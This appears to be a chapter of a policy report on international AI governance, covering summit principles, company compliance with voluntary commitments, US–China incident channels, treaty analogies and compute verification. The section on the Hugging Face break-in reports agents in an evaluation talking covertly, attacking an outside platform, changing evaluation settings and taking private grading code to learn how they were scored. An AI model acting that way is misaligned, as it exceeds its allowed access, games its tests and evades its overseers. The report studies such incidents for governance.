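*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the ten principles. They describe AI as an engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design, with its benefits and burdens shared fairly. Anyone with power over the technology should be accountable. Other principles concern work and education. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports what may be the most definite point, that a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom.

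It is unclear whether anyone has signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the document, mentions only contributors from those companies and says the aim was not to prescribe a system of regulation. Faisal found no list of signatories. The foundation's account is safer to rely on, and on that account the principles are a statement of values that a company can welcome without promising anything. They set no deadline and name very few actions that a researcher could use to measure compliance in 2028.

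The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to adopt a Manchester Compact on AI in November 2027. A more specific pledge came from Washington on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

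It is a national pledge, but unlike the Dumfries House text, it sets deadlines. According to LaCasse, the companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

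### Measured compliance

The most thorough study of whether companies keep such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It examines eight earlier voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

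The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

The scores for individual promises are more revealing than the averages.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
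|---|---|
| Reports its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best where the promised action cost little or helped their business. Reporting capabilities is much like advertising, and all 16 companies met the second indicator by belonging to the same government-run consortium. They did worst where they had to spend money or let outsiders see something sensitive. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the American safety institute direct access to their models.

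Security for model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure is consistent with their company scores. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two-thirds, and neither of the remaining two could have scored higher than two-thirds. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half the companies made no audio or visual models and so met most of that commitment's terms by default.

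A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence of compliance, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some companies that scored zero on weight security largely do not develop their own models. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta received a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

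The Seoul commitments are easier to check, since a company has either published a safety framework or not. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, collects and compares these frameworks. At the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, it counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them among the 20 signatories. So 60% of signatories had met the simplest part of the promise. None of the Chinese signatories was among the twelve.

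The publication of a safety framework is weak evidence of its quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

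These criteria are stricter than anything the companies accepted in Seoul, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company kept a fifth of its promise. However, the frameworks generally failed to specify the capability at which the company would pause development. Without such a threshold, the promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous commits a company to very little in practice.

### Groundwork or substitute

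The best argument for summits is that a specific public promise with a deadline can change what companies do years before a treaty could. When companies signed the Seoul commitments, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published anything like a safety framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which was the deadline, and xAI published a draft. Some might have written one eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

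Kerry and colleagues argue more broadly for many overlapping forums instead of one central body, because the others can carry on if one fails, and governments can see which approaches work. The record partly supports this, since the institutes continued their joint tests after the United States and Britain split from most of the other participants at the Paris summit. But overlap also allows a company or government to choose the forum with the weakest requirements.

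Critics say this activity replaces action, letting hosts claim a success and companies take credit for responsibility while the pressure for legislation eases. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They could not measure how often this happens because they had no data on what the companies were doing before they signed. The earliest signatories scored highest, and the researchers suspect that these companies' practices already matched the commitments better. If so, much of the measured compliance would have existed without the pledge.

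The evidence is even weaker for the stronger claim that pledges delay law. The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Three years later, the White House obtained another set of voluntary commitments instead of regulation. The critics would have predicted this, but the United States had also changed presidents, and the new administration had opposed AI regulation from the start.

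## Information-sharing and incident warnings

Few of the companies that made pledges to the White House in 2023 could show that they shared non-public information with their own government. Sharing between governments is even harder, because the country that knows most about a dangerous model may be a military rival. But even rivals have reasons to share, because a weakness in one laboratory's safeguards probably exists in others, and a government that knows about a malfunction abroad is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

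The possible arrangements form a ladder, from swapping research papers to reporting an accident within hours because the law requires it.

| Arrangement | What a state sends | Who decides whether to send it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of safety research | Papers and general lessons, mostly public already | The sender | The international scientific assessments |
| Agreed test methods | Testing procedures and sometimes results | The sender | The safety institutes' joint tests |
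| Voluntary incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | The sender | The US–China channel agreed in 2026 |
| General legal duty to share | Whatever the sender considers relevant | In practice, the sender | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
| Legal duty to report by a deadline | Set facts about a defined kind of incident | The sender, but by agreed criteria | Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease |

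Of the forms of sharing in the table, only the one in the last row is hard cooperation. The Council of Europe's convention lets a state choose what information is "relevant", so a state would find it hard to breach its duty to share. If a state had to report a defined incident within 24 hours, outsiders could check whether it had complied. No treaty yet imposes such a duty on states for AI incidents.

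Even mandatory reporting can be less intrusive than voluntary sharing, because disclosing when and where an accident happened reveals far less than disclosing a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards.

### What rivals can share safely

One objection to sharing safety research with a rival is that some of it also makes models more capable. Training chatbots on human feedback, for example, came partly out of safety research and helped turn language models into commercial products.

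Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argued that the danger of cooperation depends on the area of research. They asked whether joint work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to cause harm. They concluded that two areas may be suitable. One is research into verification mechanisms, the technical means of checking claims about AI systems. The other is shared protocols, such as agreed steps for a developer to follow when a model escapes its test environment.

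Verification methods and protocols come out best for fairly clear reasons. Both sides have to understand a verification method before either will trust it, so openness helps make it useful. A protocol describes what people should do, and they can usually write it down without revealing how anyone's model works.

Joint evaluations are harder because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains clues about which steps are difficult, and a rival could learn from the results what the model can do. Two governments could still compare how they run tests, such as how many attempts they allow or how they check an automated judge, while keeping the dangerous questions and the scores private.

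Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from the technical features of each area and did not measure what rivals had gained or lost from working together. Governments could use their conclusion to decide where to start, but it does not prove that these areas are safe.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended similar limits for political reasons. They wanted American and Chinese officials to exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability, without negotiating an arms-control agreement. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda.

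### The parts of a warning system

Warnings are more urgent than research and need more organisation. Governments must first decide what counts as an incident. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests a list that includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. The list is a good start, but "significant" is open to interpretation. Officials will stop reading the alerts if the definition is too broad, and will never hear about near misses if it is too narrow.

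Somebody must then decide whether an event fits the definition. The state where it happened usually knows the most about it, but also has the most reason to keep quiet. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes limiting the channel to shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by non-state actors, and sending clearly adversarial incidents elsewhere, which would keep the channel from filling up with accusations. But a call would be most useful in the first hours of a cyberattack, when both sides may be unsure whether they face a hostile government or a runaway AI agent.

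A reporting deadline has little effect unless the parties agree on when it starts. It could start when a company notices something odd, when the company tells its government or when officials finish their assessment, and these may be weeks apart. The GCSP piece proposes a deadline of about 72 hours. The main international rules on nuclear accidents and disease are both stricter than this, although the piece argues that 72 hours would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. Three days is also a long time when software agents can try thousands of attacks in an hour.

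Who receives a warning affects how candid it will be. Two governments can set up a direct line quickly and keep it private, but third countries that are equally exposed learn nothing. An international agency could warn everyone, but with more leaks and more politics.

Confidentiality matters more for AI incidents than for most other accidents, because a full description of an unrepaired weakness is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it. One solution is to first send a short notice with enough detail for the recipient to protect itself, then send the technical explanation after the repair.

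Finally, the parties need to agree on what happens after an alert. The recipient might have to acknowledge it, be allowed to ask questions, or promise not to exploit what it has learned. Without such an understanding, a government that sends a warning takes a risk without knowing what it will get in return.

### The US–China dialogue and channel

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, described them as "in-depth, professional and constructive", but there was no second round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the stall on who attended and want future delegations to pair senior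 officials with real technical experts.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, at talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The two countries had by then held their first dialogue under the new arrangement, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

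Both governments announced the result after the visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The wording is almost the same in the Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments evidently agreed on the wording together, since they often describe the same meeting quite differently.

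According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statements call it artificial intelligence throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, but it would need attention in any text that defined an incident. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a channel limited to superintelligence would not cover any system that exists today.

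Neither government published how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that it was also still unknown who would staff the channel and how the countries would respond to an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had said only that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

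Going by what the two governments have published, the channel is soft cooperation, because it obliges neither side to send a warning. Some commentators have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was like the channel in that neither government had to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a duty to warn in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war.

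Governments can also cut off voluntary communication when relations are worst. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular, narrow talks modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. That agreement dates from 1998, so such talks can last. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

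This is a reason to use the line routinely, as *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends. Officials who exchange minor technical notices every month will at least know whom to call. The two militaries may get a similar line, since China and the US also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

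### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Three people have described what the leaders agreed, but none quoted a joint text.

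Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described this as an agreement to establish guardrails, which is more than the quoted remarks support. The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of the technology.

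In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's position, reports no reply from Trump, and mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

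Bessent gave the most specific version on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but later said that no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second commitment is narrower because it would let a commander approve an operation and leave every strike within it to software.

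The evidence best supports the conclusion that both leaders favour human control of AI in general terms. The promise about military decisions is plausible, but it rests on Bessent's word, and Xinhua's report does not include it. By contrast, both governments announced the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Minimum guardrails" is best read as describing Trump's attitude, which has changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any.

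None of these accounts reports that the incident channel had opened or that officials had held the talks due in November. The leaders are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Two binding duties to warn

States have accepted binding duties to warn each other in other fields, usually after one state failed to give a timely warning. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. China was slow to report the SARS outbreak that began in late 2002, and in 2005 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations to require much faster notice.

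| | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | US–China AI channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for safety in another state | An event that meets two of four criteria, or a case of one of four named diseases | Not public |
| **Who decides** | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where it happens, though WHO can make inquiries | Apparently the sender |
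| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state's own assessment | None announced |
| **Recipient** | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | WHO | The other government |
| **Confidentiality** | The sender may provide information in confidence | WHO may pass details to other states only under set conditions | Not public |
| **What follows** | The sender provides updates and answers questions | The state keeps reporting, and WHO may declare an emergency | Not public |

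The nuclear convention requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident, along with what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures. The convention is less precise about when a state must report, because the responsible state judges whether a release could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that most likely came from the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no state reported an accident. The levels in western Europe were too low to endanger health, so it is unclear whether any state had a duty to report.

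The health regulations depend less on one government's judgment. Officials assess whether an event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it poses a significant risk of international spread, and whether it poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. WHO can also act on press reports and other unofficial sources. It can ask the government to verify them, and the government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

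COVID-19 tested this system severely. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received details of 44 cases on 3 January. The virus's genome became public on 11 January. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded it more than a week earlier. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January.

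The rules helped WHO learn of the outbreak early and demand an answer, but gave it no right to enter the country, see patient data or obtain the genome. The 24-hour deadline was also less demanding than it sounds, because it runs from the government's assessment, not from an alert like the one a Wuhan doctor gave local health officials on 27 December.

In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for WHO's members, found that the regulations constrained rapid action more than they helped it. The panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. It also criticized the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen, even though WHO had already issued its highest alert.

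Honest reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reported a serious failure at one of its AI companies might likewise expect other countries to block the company's products. Neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations impose a fine for failing to report, so a government can easily have more reason to stay silent than to report.

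Countries can detect radiation and viruses that cross their borders, but an AI incident inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. An AI treaty would therefore depend more on honest reporting or inspection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows what such rules would demand. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings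 and retrieved private grading code.

No nuclear or health treaty applies to any of this, but their rules can be carried over by analogy.

Under a rule like the nuclear convention's, the American government would be responsible for the incident because OpenAI is under its jurisdiction. It would have to warn the affected states and a central agency at once, but only if the attack had affected safety in another country or might do so. Washington could argue that it had no duty to warn because Hugging Face is an American company. But developers in many countries, including China, publish their models on Hugging Face, and people all over the world download them. If the agents could have altered the model files, the duty would almost certainly apply. If they could only read files about the evaluation, it probably would not.

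A rule like the one in the health regulations would be harder to avoid. The event was plainly unusual, so a yes to one more of the rule's questions would be enough to require notification. An attack by several hundred agents on an outside company looks serious even if the damage was small, and the platform's role in distributing models creates some risk of spread. The American government would therefore have had to notify the central agency within 24 hours of assessing the event.

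The nuclear and health models differ more clearly on the commands that agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. Nothing crossed a border, so the nuclear rule would not require a warning. The health rule might, because the event was unusual and arguably serious. This is an advantage of the health model for AI safety, since a loss of control inside a laboratory is the kind of near miss that other developers would most want to hear about.

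The US–China channel would not have required either government to share information. The two governments agreed on it two months later, and each still appears free to stay silent.

Another problem with both treaty models is that their duties fall on states, while the first people to notice an AI incident will usually work for a company. A government cannot report an incident it does not know about, so domestic law has to get the information from companies to the government, and existing laws do this slowly.

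| Law | Would it have covered the break-in? | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Arguable | The developer to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | Arguable | The developer to the European Commission's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code |

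The GCSP piece describes SB 53 as requiring reports of stolen weights and loss of control, but the law counts such events only if they cause death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but exempts behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to test hacking. Lawyers could dispute whether it was also designed to elicit an escape, and the dispute could last well beyond the 15-day reporting deadline.

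The European rule comes closest to a binding duty to warn across borders, since it can require an American company to report to a foreign authority. But the AI Act regulates models on the European market, and it is uncertain whether it covers agents still being tested. The reports also go only to the European Union.

A treaty with a 24-hour deadline would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report within hours, which they would not welcome. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A company that expects its first report to become evidence against it will ask its lawyers before it warns anyone. Legislators could protect prompt reports from use in court, but that would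 reduce the pressure that liability puts on companies to prevent incidents.

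## Verifying that an agreement is kept

If a government conceals an AI incident that it has a duty to report, other governments can object only if they find out. Limits on AI development have the same weakness, and a state that obeys a limit while its rival secretly ignores it may end up worse off than with no agreement. The remedy is verification, which means checking, by methods the other parties can trust, that a state is keeping its commitments.

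Interest in verification has grown quickly. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, argued that verification could let the US and China cooperate on a wider range of risks.

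Many of the technical ideas go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the model weights they hold. Developers would keep records that prove which training run produced those weights, and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips. Monitoring the chip supply chain would stop anyone from building a large untracked stock.

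### Why chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases verification on accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips, because chips are physical, specialised and expensive, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months. Dangerous algorithms, data and finished models are harder to limit directly because people can copy them onto a few drives. Electricity is easier to observe but has many other uses.

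Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

Governments have hardly used this advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

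Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the state describe its declared uses of chips truthfully? Did those uses comply with the rules? Did the state also use its declared data centres for undeclared work? Does it have chips that it never declared? A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of declared sites is of little use if the state can easily hide others.

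In practice, verifiers would have to check four things.

| What to check | Method | What it reveals | How a state could evade it | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | Factory monitoring, registers, spot checks | How many new chips exist and where they went | Hide older chips or divert new ones in transit | Physical checks are usable now, remote location checks are at an early stage |
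| Declared data centres | Inspectors, cameras, seals | Number and type of chips, and whether they are on | Build hidden rooms or run forbidden work on permitted chips | Long established in arms control |
| Work the chips are doing | Records on the chip, network taps, power sensors, repeat calculations | Whether the work matches the declaration | Tamper with chips, fake records or stay within the margin of error | Pilots and designs, few tests against a determined cheat |
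| Hidden sites | Satellites, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence | Undeclared data centres | Use small, disguised or scattered sites | Fairly good above about 10,000 chips, poor below |

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

To track new chips, inspectors would record them at the factory, follow them through packaging and sale, and check random samples until owners destroyed the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because nobody can secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved, though this judgement considers only technical feasibility, not whether governments would agree.

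Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

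*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to establish where a chip is. Inspectors could check in person, which is possible immediately but requires access. Alternatively, the chip could prove its location remotely. In one version, it would reply to a signed message from a server in a known place, and the delay before the reply would set an upper limit on its distance from the server. An owner might defeat this by tampering with the chip or refusing to install the necessary software.

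The United States already needs such checks to enforce its export controls on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established and somewhat less invasive. It suggests that export enforcement could test methods for a later treaty.

Arms control offers several models for inspecting declared sites. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency instead employs international inspectors. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control at Uppsala University. The centre expects an AI treaty to need a combination of existing models.

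An inspector in a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register and confirm that a machine is off. Visits during construction would make it harder to add a hidden room. But nobody can tell by looking at a running chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

### What the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a party that evaded one would still have to evade the others.

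The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software, and that software could then make the chip sign a record of the code and data it used. Confidential computing lets an outsider run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

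On-chip records would reveal more than any outside measurement, but existing chip security features have often proved vulnerable. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. A government attempting the same would have far more resources. Engineers usually cannot fix a flaw in a chip's physical design after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

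Network taps and analog sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. Both sides can examine them, and owners can add them to existing equipment. Taps would sample the data that passes between chips, and analysts would compare it with what the declared work should produce. The most powerful version, which records all traffic between chips, would need redesigned networking hardware.

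Sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. A data centre that used more power than its declared work required might also be doing undeclared work. Verifiers could not tell from power readings alone what that work was, so they would also repeat random segments of a declared training run on secure computers and check that they got roughly the same result. A cheat could try to invent segments that pass this test, and researchers have not fully solved that problem. A small training run could also go undetected if it fell within the measurements' margin of error.

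The people-based layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and governments could start using them soonest. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it is hard to keep so many people quiet. But a government planning to cheat could use a small group and watch it closely. As AI automates more engineering, fewer people will need to know about the violation.

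The six layers provide less redundancy for detecting hidden sites than for detecting false declarations. Taps and sensors work only on chips that inspectors have found. The technical layers depend on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on hardware that cannot run without permission, to rule out hidden chips.

The newest designs are meant to reduce how much rivals have to trust each other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data, but an auditor can later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator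 cannot substitute more innocent data because its fingerprint would not match.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that uses simple analog parts both sides can inspect, repeated calculations, and physical monitoring, so the two governments don't need a digital chip they both trust. According to a companion post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the system succeeds if it would very probably expose a violation large enough to matter, even if it doesn't stop every violation.

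These designs are still incomplete. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, which discusses the same design, a contributor recommends starting with inference (running finished models) because methods for verifying training are not ready. Cankaya and colleagues also explicitly exclude undeclared chips from their scope.

Ansari's ratings of hardware methods suggest that the methods a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Software that classifies a data centre's work from signals such as power and network use identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in tests under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. On-chip counters that reliably record FLOP still need basic development. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four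 years to deploy widely.

### Finding hidden sites

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size typically has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

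In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but it could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

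These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A state might bury a data centre or put it inside an existing factory, but the construction would involve more people who could reveal it. The state could also spread training over many small sites, which would make satellites and inspections less useful, but it would still need to obtain the chips. Sales records and whistleblowers may therefore matter more than satellites.

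### The 2025 superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed draft of a treaty built on such checks. Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI.

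The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms will make models of a given size more capable. Others disagree about the number, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set ceilings from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

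The draft would bring nearly all AI chips under monitoring to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

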